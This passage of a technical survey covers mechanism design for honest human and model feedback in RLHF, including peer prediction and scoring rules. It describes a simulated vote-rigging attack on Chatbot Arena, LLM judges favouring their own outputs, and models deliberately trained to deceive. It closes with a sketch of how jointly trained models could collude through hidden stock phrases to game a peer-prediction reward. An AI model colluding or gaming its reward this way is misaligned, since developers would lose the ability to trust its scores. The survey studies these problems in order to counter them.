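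Random dictatorship does achieve 1/k when no reward is negative, because each evaluator has a 1/k chance of getting their best policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that RLHF comes close to this rule in the special case where evaluators always choose the output they prefer and each supplies the same share of the judgements on every kind of question. If nine of ten evaluators then prefer program A and one prefers B, a model that reproduces their choices writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, even if B deletes customers. Optimising harder to remove those bad outputs would take the model away from random dictatorship and its guarantee.

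They also consider a model that will face many separate choices between two outputs. If evaluators' rewards add up across these choices, holding a vote on each one is strategyproof, because exaggerating a preference has no effect on the vote. But ignoring how strong preferences are can leave everybody worse off. Suppose three engineers vote on whether a model should add comments, tests and references to its code. Each gains 3 points from a different addition and loses 1 point from each of the other two. They vote down every addition by two to one, so each gets 0 points. If the model had made all three additions, each engineer would have gained 1 point.

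### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues try to avoid the impossibility result by restricting which policies are possible. They assume that the average features a policy can achieve fill a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. Under this assumption, a model that can write anything from no comments to full documentation, and anything from no tests to complete ones, can combine any level of documentation with any level of testing.

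The pessimistic median method fits each evaluator's feature weights separately and builds a region of plausible weights around each estimate. It takes the median weight for each feature under every combination of weights from those regions, then picks the policy with the best worst-case score across those medians.

If the weights are known exactly, the best policy maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. Suppose an evaluator likes tests but the median weight on tests is negative. The evaluator's honest weight is already above the median, so reporting a higher one changes nothing, and reporting a lower one can't help. The same reasoning applies to each feature separately, so the method is strategyproof.

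It fails if features compete for space. Suppose a reply has room for worked examples or references but not both, and three evaluators give them these weights:

| Evaluator | Worked examples | References |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Cara | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The method picks references. But if Ana reports 0.9 for worked examples and 0 for references, the medians become 0.9 and 0.6, and she gets the worked examples she prefers. In a box, the reply would have included both, and she would have had no reason to lie. Stanford gives a more serious case of conflicting features, in which a very helpful answer may necessarily carry some risk of harm.

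Even when the box assumption holds, evaluators can gain a little by misreporting, because errors in estimating the weights can shift the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gain by a constant times

κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons from each evaluator, and κ measures how well those comparisons cover the policies that training might produce. This formula leaves out logarithmic terms. Good coverage of the best policy alone isn't enough, because a false report could push training towards a very different one. Evaluators can't change κ themselves, since the developers choose the pairs.

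*Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, another proposal from 2025, also limits, but does not eliminate, the gain from misreporting. It treats evaluators as groups, each of which cares only about how often the policy produces its favourite output. Each group does best by naming that favourite truthfully, but it may still gain a bounded amount by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

### When more evaluators make the bound worse

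For the pessimistic median, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the shortfall by roughly

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and a coverage factor in the second term. They conclude that the method converges to the best policy as the numbers of evaluators and comparisons grow. But the k in the second term means that the two numbers can't grow at any rates the developers like. If the number of evaluators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons just to keep that term from growing. For it to vanish as the crowd grows, n has to grow faster than k².

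With four features, ten evaluators and 10,000 comparisons from each, the two terms are 0.63 and 0.20. With 40 evaluators making the same number of comparisons each, they are 0.32 and 0.80, so the total rises from 0.83 to 1.12. To keep the second term at 0.20, each of the 40 evaluators would have to make 160,000 comparisons, for a total of 64 times as much data as with ten evaluators. The sum of the two terms therefore doesn't establish convergence when only the number of evaluators grows, which is one of the three limits distinguished earlier.

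A larger bound doesn't necessarily mean a larger shortfall, and the extra k may reflect the method or the proof more than the difficulty of the problem. The paper's best lower limit on the shortfall for any method is proportional to √(d/n), without the k. The k also remains in the bound when all evaluators have the same preferences, although developers who knew this could pool their data.

The first term has a more serious flaw. The proof relies on a lemma that, for any distribution with tails that are thin enough, the median of the evaluators' weights approaches their average as the crowd grows. This is false when preferences are skewed. If 60% of people want a setting of 0 and 40% want 10, the median stays near 0 and the average near 4, however many people take part.

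Suppose the engineers voting on comments, tests and references include equal numbers of each type, and the policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. Every feature has a median weight of −1 and an average weight of ⅓. The median method sets all three features to −1, which gives every engineer a reward of −1, while setting them all to 1 would give every engineer a reward of 1. More engineers and more comparisons won't close this 2-point gap, so the convergence result needs an extra assumption, for example that preferences are spread symmetrically around their average.

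### Charging evaluators for their influence

Developers who can use money have another option. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism asks participants what each policy is worth to them, picks the policy with the highest total, and charges each participant for the loss they cause to the others:

payment = (best total the others could have had without this participant) − (the others' total under the chosen policy)

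Suppose three companies will use the same model. The first values policy X at £60, while the second and third value policy Y at £40 and £10. X wins by £60 to £50. The first company pays £50, the value the others lose by not getting Y, and comes out £10 ahead. Claiming X was worth £1,000 would not change its payment. If the second company claimed Y was worth £51, Y would win, but the company would have to pay £50 for a policy worth only £40 to it.

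A participant does best by reporting its values honestly. Its net gain is its own true value for the chosen policy plus the other participants' reported values for it, minus an amount that its report can't affect. The developers choose the policy with the highest total reported value, so an honest report leads them to the policy that gives the participant its highest net gain.

VCG avoids the earlier impossibility result by assuming that people measure their gains in money and can pay. Hao and Duan (2026) note in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that Sun and colleagues applied payments of this general kind to language models in 2024. Sun and colleagues' setting has several reward models, which makes sense for organisations that want a shared system tuned to their needs, but less sense for contractors, who expect developers to pay them. Kleine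 Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

The mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion and fake identities, as Stanford points out. Suppose the second and third companies each claim that Y is worth £70. Y now wins by £140 to £60. Either company's £70 would have beaten £60 without the other's, so neither changed the result alone and neither pays anything. One company could do the same by registering under two names.

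### Giving accurate evaluators more weight

Hao and Duan use influence as the reward for honesty. In their model, workers report how likely it is that one of two answers is correct, for example about whether a road is congested. A platform combines the reports into training data. Later, it checks what actually happened, perhaps from sensors in the road, and updates each worker's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

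where α sets how fast weights change. The squared error matters. A worker who believes that congestion is 60% likely expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 60%, 0.28 if they report 80% and 0.40 if they report 100%.

A weighting rule that looks reasonable can reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan give the example of a platform that assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome (coded as 1 for congestion and 0 otherwise), ½ to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. A worker who believes congestion is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting that honestly, but 0.6 from reporting 80%.

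They also prove that their method eventually does almost as well as the best single worker. With N workers and T rounds, its total squared error exceeds that worker's by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). The median has no such guarantee, because it never lets the most accurate worker alone determine the result, even when everyone is honest.

The bound is weak over realistic periods, though. Hao and Duan suggest weekly updates. With 50 workers, the bound allows an extra error of 0.58 per round after a year, while a worker who always reported 50% would have an error of only 0.25. The bound takes 282 weeks, more than five years, to fall below 0.25. Actual performance could be much better than the bound.

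The larger problem with evaluators who want to steer the model is that the proof assumes workers care about their total weight over time. Someone who wants traffic kept off their own street may report honestly on other roads for months, build up weight, and then use it to give false reports about that street more influence. Their weight would fall afterwards, but they may not mind. Similarly, an engineer could be honest about correctness and lie only about programs in a rival's style. The method also requires someone to check the answers eventually, so it can't be used for programs whose faults nobody will ever recognise.

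### Large crowds and organised blocs

Strategic misreporting may seem less worrying with thousands of evaluators, because each has little influence. In 2019 the economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish formalized this idea as strategyproofness in the large. A procedure has this property if honest reporting comes arbitrarily close to being each participant's best choice as the population grows, provided that the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution in which every possible report has some chance.

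Having many participants discourages lying under some rules but not others. In an auction for many identical items where winners pay their own bids, underbidding is worthwhile however many people take part, because each winner sets their own price. If all winners pay the same market-clearing price, one bidder among many hardly affects it and has little to gain by lying.

Averaging reports from evaluators is like the second auction. Suppose 3,000 engineers choose the level of comments, and 1,000 want 2, 1,000 want 3 and 1,000 want 10. An engineer who wants 2 and reports 0 moves the average by less than 0.001, which isn't worth much effort or any risk of being caught. But if lying takes no effort and carries no risk, and everyone who wants less than the average reports 0, the average still falls from 5 to 3.3, as it did with three engineers. Strategyproofness in the large limits how much one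 person can gain by lying, but it doesn't limit the combined effect of many people lying for tiny gains.

It also assumes that people report independently, which members of an organised bloc don't. A bloc's influence on the average depends on its share of the evaluators, even though each member's influence shrinks as the crowd grows. If 5% of evaluators switch their reports from 0 to 10 together, the average rises by half a point whether there are a hundred evaluators or a million.

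The median is harder to manipulate. If a bloc submits 10s that make up 5% of all reports, the median moves only to about the 53rd percentile of the other reports. On a single scale with single-peaked preferences, no group can misreport to the benefit of all its members, a result that Hao and Duan trace to Moulin. This result doesn't cover one person with a thousand accounts, who adds extra voters instead of misreporting a preference. It also doesn't extend to medians taken separately for each feature. The engineers who disagreed about comments, tests and references would all gain by agreeing to claim they liked everything.

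### Evidence of manipulation

A small number of false judgements can have a large effect, and the clearest recent evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, and a high rank is valuable publicity. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, to avoid corrupting the live site.

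Voting for a chosen model whenever it appears is a slow way to raise its ranking, because the site has more than 190 models and any one of them appears in only about 1% of contests. Earlier work had found that gaining a single place could take over 10,000 votes. Min and colleagues also used contests in which the favoured model didn't appear. All the scores are fitted together, so a vote against a close rival in these contests still lowers the rival's score, and nearly every vote can be useful. By guessing which models had written the anonymous answers, they improved rankings with hundreds of rigged votes. In one simulation, a small model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes had raised it by one.

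The researchers reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in September 2024. They also tested several defences but considered none sufficient. Their results show what an attacker could do, but don't show that anyone has done it. Leaderboard votes don't train a model directly, but when a reward model is fitted to pooled comparisons, one judgement can likewise change the scores of outputs that the evaluator never saw.

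There is better evidence that people misreport when it benefits them in other ways. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk lied on screening questions to get better-paid tasks. They also mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to give their forecasts more influence. Neither example involves people trying to change how an AI system behaves, and misreporting by evaluators who care only about pay requires different remedies.

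### Models that prefer their own outputs

Model evaluators can also favour one side. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses the term self-preference for a language model judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. If developers use such a judge to train other models, those models can acquire its preferences.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to earlier tests that simply asked a model whether its own text was better than another model's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses it by comparing how a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with how a panel of other models ranks that same answer. If both rank it first, the measure attributes the ranking to quality rather than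 bias.

Every model tested ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did. Hiding the models' names made little difference, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the names were visible. Removing the scoring guidelines didn't weaken it either. The models also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount.

This looks more like a systematic error than strategic misreporting. The models favoured their own answers without being told which ones were theirs, and the authors describe the effect as an affinity for a kind of output rather than recognition of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a model) and other work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. A judge that finds familiar text better will give the same verdict under a strategyproof rule, because it isn't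 responding to the rule's incentives.

When developers combine verdicts from several judges, taking the median or majority limits the influence of one biased judge, but not of several that share a bias. If three of five judges come from the same model family, they can decide every close contest in that family's favour, even if the developers chose five different models to get independent opinions.

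## Paying for honest judgements without knowing the answer

Many evaluators want to be paid and have no wish to steer a model. Reading a program carefully takes them far longer than picking the one with tidier comments. Developers can influence these evaluators through pay, but they can't simply pay for correct judgements, because they usually don't know which program is better when they ask.

One way round this is to hide some questions with known answers among the rest. Another is to pay each evaluator according to how their answers relate to other evaluators' answers. Developers can also apply both methods to models, using a training reward instead of money.

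### Questions with known answers

A golden question looks like any other task, but the developers already know the answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract that pays evaluators a basic wage, plus a bonus if they do well enough on n of these questions. The developers can't observe how hard anyone works. In one version of the model, an evaluator reads some share of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest.

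Suppose the bonus requires a score of 80% on the golden questions, and careful reading always gives the right answer to them. Someone who reads 80% of the pairs then gets 90% right on average, and someone who reads 70% gets 85%. Their chances of a bonus are:

| Golden questions | Reads 80% of pairs | Reads 70% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 83% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 93% |

Cutting back from 80% to 70% lowers the chance of a bonus by 13 percentage points with 20 questions, but by only 7 points with 100. A more accurate test therefore makes it safer to do just enough to pass.

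The company can respond by moving the pass mark closer to the effort it wants, but evaluators who work that hard will then sometimes fail through bad luck. Liu and colleagues prove that, as a result, the variance of the test result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, whereas it would fall exponentially if effort were fixed. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks at the same slow rate, so using 100 questions instead of 25 cuts that loss by a little more than half. The proof assumes that evaluators dislike uncertain pay.

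Golden questions need clear answers, because random answers are hard to distinguish from honest ones when people disagree. They should also resemble the other tasks, or evaluators will spot them and put less effort into the rest. The paper suggests choosing the pairs that a reward model is most certain about. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model agreed with the human label for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

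This method could reinforce a mistake that evaluators and the reward model share. If program B's tidy comments make the reward model certain that B is better, the pair becomes a golden question with the wrong answer, and an evaluator who finds B's fault may lose the bonus. Liu and colleagues recommend that experts check the chosen questions, but those experts would have to notice the fault themselves. Clear cases also tend to be easy, so an evaluator who skims may pass the test and still misjudge the hard cases.

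In an experiment with 90 people on the research platform Prolific, the researchers compared golden questions with explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". For both kinds of check, people who answered every one correctly were also more accurate on the ordinary questions than people who missed any, but the gap was larger for golden questions. Golden questions are therefore better at identifying careful evaluators, but this comparison doesn't show that they made anyone more careful.

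### Predicting what a colleague will say

Peer prediction scores a report by how well it predicts other people's reports, so it doesn't need known answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. Their mechanism uses a person's report to work out what that person should expect a colleague to report, then scores that expectation against the colleague's actual report, according to the summary in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016).

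Suppose two engineers each find half of all programs good, and they agree on 80% of programs. An engineer who finds a program good should believe there is an 80% chance that the other does too. The mechanism treats a report of "good" as a prediction of 80% that the colleague will say "good", and a report of "faulty" as a prediction of 20%. The engineer's score is 1 minus the squared error of the prediction. If the colleague is honest, an engineer who finds the program good expects a score of 0.84 for saying so and 0.48 for saying "faulty".

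Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but so is giving the same answer every time without looking, as in the thermometer example. If both engineers always say "good", each scores 0.96, more than honest engineers score. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports don't depend on what anyone learned about the programs. Gao and colleagues cite earlier proofs that peer prediction always has such equilibria.

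Miller's mechanism also requires the designer to know how often evaluators agree. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, avoids this by asking evaluators for both their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The score for their own answer is

ln(share of people who gave it / share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. They also earn more if their predictions are accurate.

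Suppose people predict that 20% of engineers will report a fault in a program, and 40% do. Reporting the fault earns ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, while calling the program good earns ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.29. So a minority can earn more than the majority if it is larger than people predicted. This rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do. An engineer who has found the fault will therefore expect the others to underestimate how many people found it.

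Gao and colleagues note that Prelec's guarantee requires infinitely many participants. Later versions need only three, but evaluators still have to judge the programs and predict other people's answers.

### Subtracting agreement on different items

Paying evaluators whenever their answers match would be much simpler, but it encourages them to give the most popular answer. If only 40% of engineers would notice a fault, an engineer who finds it has a 40% chance of matching a colleague by reporting it and a 60% chance by saying nothing.

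The multi-task version of peer prediction corrects for this by using several items. It pays for agreement on the same item and subtracts agreement across different items:

score = P(same answer on the same item) − P(same answer on different items)

The second term measures how often two people would agree even if their answers didn't depend on the item. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced the idea in 2013 for questions with two possible answers, and Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended it to questions with more in 2016.

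For the two engineers, who find half the programs good and agree on 80%, the average scores are:

| What both engineers do | Agreement on the same program | Agreement on different programs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Approve the longer half | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The correction removes the reward for always saying "good". But engineers who approve every program above the median length earn more than careful ones, with hardly any effort. The formula rewards them because their answers vary between programs but always match each other on the same program.

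If length is unrelated to quality, an engineer who judges by length earns 0 when the other judges carefully, so careful judgement is an equilibrium. But if the other judges by length, judging carefully also earns 0, while judging by length earns 0.5, so once the shortcut has spread, anyone who stops using it earns less. The engineers can settle on the same shortcut without conspiring, because many people who skim programs will notice the same things.

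### Can any scoring rule prevent this?

Gao and colleagues prove that the problem goes beyond this formula. In their model, each evaluator can observe two things about an item. One is informative about quality but takes effort to learn. The other, such as an essay's length, takes no effort, is the same for everyone and may be unrelated to quality. The proof covers mechanisms that work for any group of three or more, need no advance knowledge of how evaluators' observations are related, and calculate pay from the reports alone. For every such mechanism, there are settings where another equilibrium pays everyone more than honest, careful reporting does.

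The reason resembles the two-world argument. Suppose that in one setting careful judgements agree 80% of the time and judgements by length always agree, and that in another these figures are swapped. Careful evaluators in the first setting produce reports with the same pattern as evaluators who judge by length in the second. A mechanism that bases payment only on the reports must pay both groups the same, so if it pays more for careful judgement in one setting, it pays more for judging by length in the other.

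The theorem doesn't prove that people will choose the more profitable equilibrium. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed. In some studies people reported truthfully, but in a 2014 study they settled on uninformative reports.

Developers can encourage honest judgements by having a trusted evaluator judge some of the items and comparing the other evaluators with the trusted one on those items. Gao and colleagues show that this takes fewer trusted judgements if developers pay a fixed amount for the unchecked items than if they use peer prediction on them, under a condition met by every applicable mechanism the researchers knew of.

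Suppose judging a program carefully takes an engineer effort worth 0.05, and the trusted evaluator agrees with careful engineers on 80% of programs. The trusted evaluator judges a share p of the programs, and engineers don't know which. If the developers use peer prediction for the rest, engineers who judge carefully earn an average of 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 after subtracting their effort, while engineers who all judge by length earn 0.5 × (1 − p). Careful engineers then earn more only if p is above 50%. If the developers pay a fixed amount for the rest, careful judgement adds 0.3p to an engineer's average pay, which exceeds the 0.05 of effort once p is above 17%. Peer prediction requires more checks here because they have to outweigh what engineers earn by all using the same shortcut.

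Fixed pay also makes careful judgement each engineer's best choice, whatever the others do. The same researchers had used a similar system to have students grade each other's work in a large class, and reported that it worked well over three years.

A 2015 proposal by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues reduces the number of trusted judgements needed by arranging evaluators in a tree. The trusted evaluator checks the top layer, and peer prediction compares each lower layer with the one above. If the checks on the top layer are strong enough, honest reporting is the only equilibrium. But the evaluators have to know which layer they are in, and the trusted evaluator has to be able to judge the items at the top. The method therefore can't be used for the program of forty thousand lines if nobody can judge it reliably.

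### Bonuses that depend on a threshold

Most of these mechanisms make honesty the best way to raise an evaluator's average score, but evaluators may care about something else. A company might pay a bonus only above some score, or stop hiring people who fall below another. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore propose a stricter standard. If the others are honest, honesty must give an evaluator at least as good a chance of reaching every possible score as any other strategy:

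P(honest score ≥ t) ≥ P(score from any other strategy ≥ t), for every t

An evaluator who prefers higher scores then does best by being honest, however much each extra point is worth to them.

The multi-task score doesn't meet this standard. Suppose the two engineers judge only two programs. An honest engineer scores 1 in 32% of cases, −1 in 2% and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.3. One who always says "good" scores 0 every time. An engineer who would lose their job for a negative score is therefore safer saying "good" without reading the programs.

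Peer truth serum, which pays more for agreement on rare answers, has the opposite problem. Suppose two engineers each find faults in 10% of programs, and both find faults in 4%. Agreeing on "faulty" pays 1/0.1 = 10, and agreeing on "good" pays 1/0.9, about 1.1. If one engineer is honest, the other earns an average of 1.33 per program by being honest and 1 by always saying "faulty". But an engineer who always says "faulty" gets the payment of 10 on 10% of programs instead of 4%, so this strategy suits someone who needs only one big payment.

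A simple remedy is to turn each score into the chance of winning a fixed prize. Because there are only two possible results, raising the average payout is the same as raising the chance of winning. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this for people who dislike risk. But the lottery wastes a lot of information. For plain agreement on 100 questions, it makes the score ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Zhang and colleagues recover some of that sensitivity by dividing the questions into groups and holding a separate lottery for each.

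Their own mechanism, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how often each answer must appear. Suppose an engineer judges 100 programs and the target is 50 of each answer. If the engineer calls 60 programs good, the mechanism changes ten of those answers, chosen at random, to "faulty", then pays the engineer for agreement between the resulting answers and a colleague's. Giving the popular answer more often no longer helps. With two possible answers, this meets the stricter standard whenever the evaluators' honest answers are positively correlated, but with more than two it may not. In simulations based on real labels, inducing the same effort also cost less with this mechanism than with the alternatives.

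The standard still covers only the case where one evaluator departs from honesty and the others don't. If both engineers instead approve the longer half of the programs, enforced agreement pays them 1, compared with about 0.8 for judging carefully.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan try to address low effort and dishonesty together, in a model built around the comparisons that RLHF uses. They define three properties a good mechanism should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. They propose a mechanism, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three.

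### Paying for agreement between rankings

Evaluators usually know more than they report. An engineer may have pages of notes on four programs when the developers want only a ranking. According to *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the guarantees of earlier mechanisms can fail in this situation because they assume that people report everything they have observed.

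Their mechanism gives an evaluator one point for each pair that a colleague ranks in the same order and takes away one for each pair ranked in the opposite order. If one engineer ranks four programs A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 4.

This works if an engineer who thinks A is better than B should always expect a colleague to be more likely to agree than disagree, whatever else is in the notes. Chen and colleagues show this holds in several standard models of ranking, including a version of Bradley-Terry for more than two items. These models treat all items alike before anyone examines them, and assume errors are more likely to preserve the true order of two items than to reverse it.

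Under these assumptions, honest ranking meets the stricter standard of Zhang and colleagues. The proof starts from any false ranking and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order until the ranking is honest. Each swap makes high payments at least as likely as before. The result also holds when evaluators differ in accuracy, and when they only name the best few items or sort items into tiers.

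Evaluators could still earn the maximum if they all ranked the programs in the order shown on screen. To prevent this, the paper recommends shuffling the order for each evaluator and rewording the responses. If evaluators then have no common way to label the items, honesty earns more on average than any other combination of strategies, except for everyone reversing their ranking, which earns the same.

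But shuffling doesn't hide which program is longer, so evaluators can still all rank by length. Chen and colleagues concede this, citing the work of Gao's team. They give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions, and say their mechanism would work less well in such cases.

Honest but biased impressions are a problem too. If every engineer gives extra credit for polish without realising it, they have the same mathematical incentive to report rankings that include this bias.

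The evidence so far comes from simulations and existing data, and no evaluators were actually paid through the mechanism. In simulated rankings, honesty did as well as the theory predicts, and payments depended more strongly on accuracy than under the other mechanisms tested. Real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi would generally have earned more than random rankings, but not at every level of payment.

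### Scoring models by how well their answers predict others

A model that golden questions have trained to answer correctly may still have become an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer its evaluator would accept. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*) try to reward honest answers without asking an evaluator which ones are right. They use a weak model, which they call an expert, only to predict what other models will say.

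Several participant models answer the same question. The method then takes every combination of a source, whose answer it is scoring, a target, whose answer the expert has to predict, and an expert. For each combination:

1. The expert gives the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's.
2. The expert sees the source's answer and gives the probability again.
3. The source earns ln P(target's answer, given source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).
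4. The expert earns ln P(target's answer, given source's answer) + ln P(target's answer), which encourages it to give honest probabilities.

If the source's answer raises the probability from 10% to 20%, the source earns ln 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the source loses the same amount. The target earns nothing in that round, but every participant also serves as a source.

The expert sees three earlier questions with answers from two students called Alice and Bob, then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers calculate the probability the expert assigns to the exact wording of Bob's answer. They expect informed answers to do well because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who fails to solve it can't easily predict the right answer.

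### Two theorems and how many models they need

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning they assign the same probability to every combination of answers before they see any. Each participant has one private "personal answer". Under these conditions, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score.

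An honest source's average score for one target is the mutual information between the source's answers and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Changing an answer according to some rule can't increase this information, but it may not reduce it either. If every participant says the opposite of what it believes and the experts know this, the participants all earn as much as they would by being honest.

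The two engineers who agree on 80% of programs would earn 0.19 per program for honest reports. If both judged by length instead, they would earn ln 2, or 0.69. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes participants can report only their personal answers or some transformation of them. It excludes the low-effort observations, such as length, on which Gao's argument depends.

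Models with different training won't really share a prior, so the second theorem allows priors to differ if they all come from the same distribution. Suppose there are m experts and n participants. If both numbers are at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

then, with probability 1 − δ, no one can gain more than ε on average by abandoning honesty alone. I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be associated with another's, L₀ limits how far two priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. Both limits are on a logarithmic scale, so L₀ = 2.5 means that one model can think an answer about 12 times as likely as another model does.

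For a question with four possible answers, let I₀ + L₀ = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula then requires

800 × ln(50 + 80) ≈ 3,900

experts, and as many participants. The training experiment had one expert and four participants.

The true requirement may be higher still. The proof refers to a term with ε² in the denominator, as the inequality it relies on would normally produce, but the theorem has only ε. Replacing ε with ε² throughout raises the number to about 51,000. The required number also grows with the number of possible answers, and the experiment used free-form answers. If we count every string of fewer than 1,024 ASCII characters, an answer space the paper mentions, the original formula requires about 4 million of each.

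These numbers are sufficient, and a much smaller group might also work, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. The theorem also applies to a variant of the method that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. With only one expert, the two versions are identical.

### Restoring honesty in a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues first trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then tried to undo the damage using peer prediction, without using the correct answers. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects.

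For each question, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Training the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs with Direct Preference Optimization recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on ratings from a model judge, whether SmolLM-135M or a model with 7 billion parameters.

That is an impressive result for such a weak expert, but the task was favourable. Three of the four participants were honest, so an honest answer could usually be used to predict other honest answers. The model could also answer many of the questions before its deceptive training. Training an ordinary Llama model with the same kind of method had little effect, so the method seems to have restored honesty without adding knowledge.

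Qiu and colleagues used a fixed set of comparisons, so the model could not try new answers and adjust to their scores. Training that allowed this would make a flaw in the scoring method much easier to exploit, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness to optimisation than they suggest.

### When a weaker expert works better

The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from copies instructed to give false but convincing answers. Model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally improved as this gap widened, and worked well when the size ratio was more than 100.

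The paper explains this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can mostly work out what happened alone, so a witness adds little. A juror who can't follow the case relies heavily on the witness, so it matters more whether the testimony is helpful or misleading. The pattern also held for a participant from Wen's reading experiment that had become misleading through RLHF rather than instructions.

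Weak experts have a less consistent advantage in head-to-head comparisons of an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher on 79% of questions. With a 3-billion expert, it scored higher on only 44%, which is worse than chance. But with a 7-billion expert, the honest copy of a 1.5-billion model scored higher 81% of the time, even though the expert was the stronger model.

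Detecting deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. In another test, with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlations between an answer's score and whether it was correct were:

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
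| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, peer prediction gave slightly higher scores to wrong answers. The best result in the table came from the largest judge. Peer prediction is therefore most attractive to developers who have only a very weak evaluator, and they need to avoid replacing that evaluator with a stronger one. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and choosing the best, so even this method needs some known answers to set up.

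They point out that these correlations are low partly because correctness is binary. When scores and accuracy are averaged over whole subjects, their correlation is 0.50. It is about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, but close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Developers need the method least in mathematics, where they can often check answers in other ways.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

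Both theorems consider one participant that departs from honesty while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants among four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

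In these tests, the deceptive models were told to be convincing, not to agree with one another. Models trained together on this reward could learn to agree. Suppose they all begin each answer with one of ten stock phrases, chosen by a hidden rule that depends on the question. From earlier examples, the expert learns that Bob's phrase always matches Alice's. Seeing Alice's answer can then be worth up to ln 10, or 2.3, from the phrase alone. Perfect agreement on a question with four equally likely answers is worth at most ln 4, or 1.4. The models could do this without communicating if they all learned the same rule.

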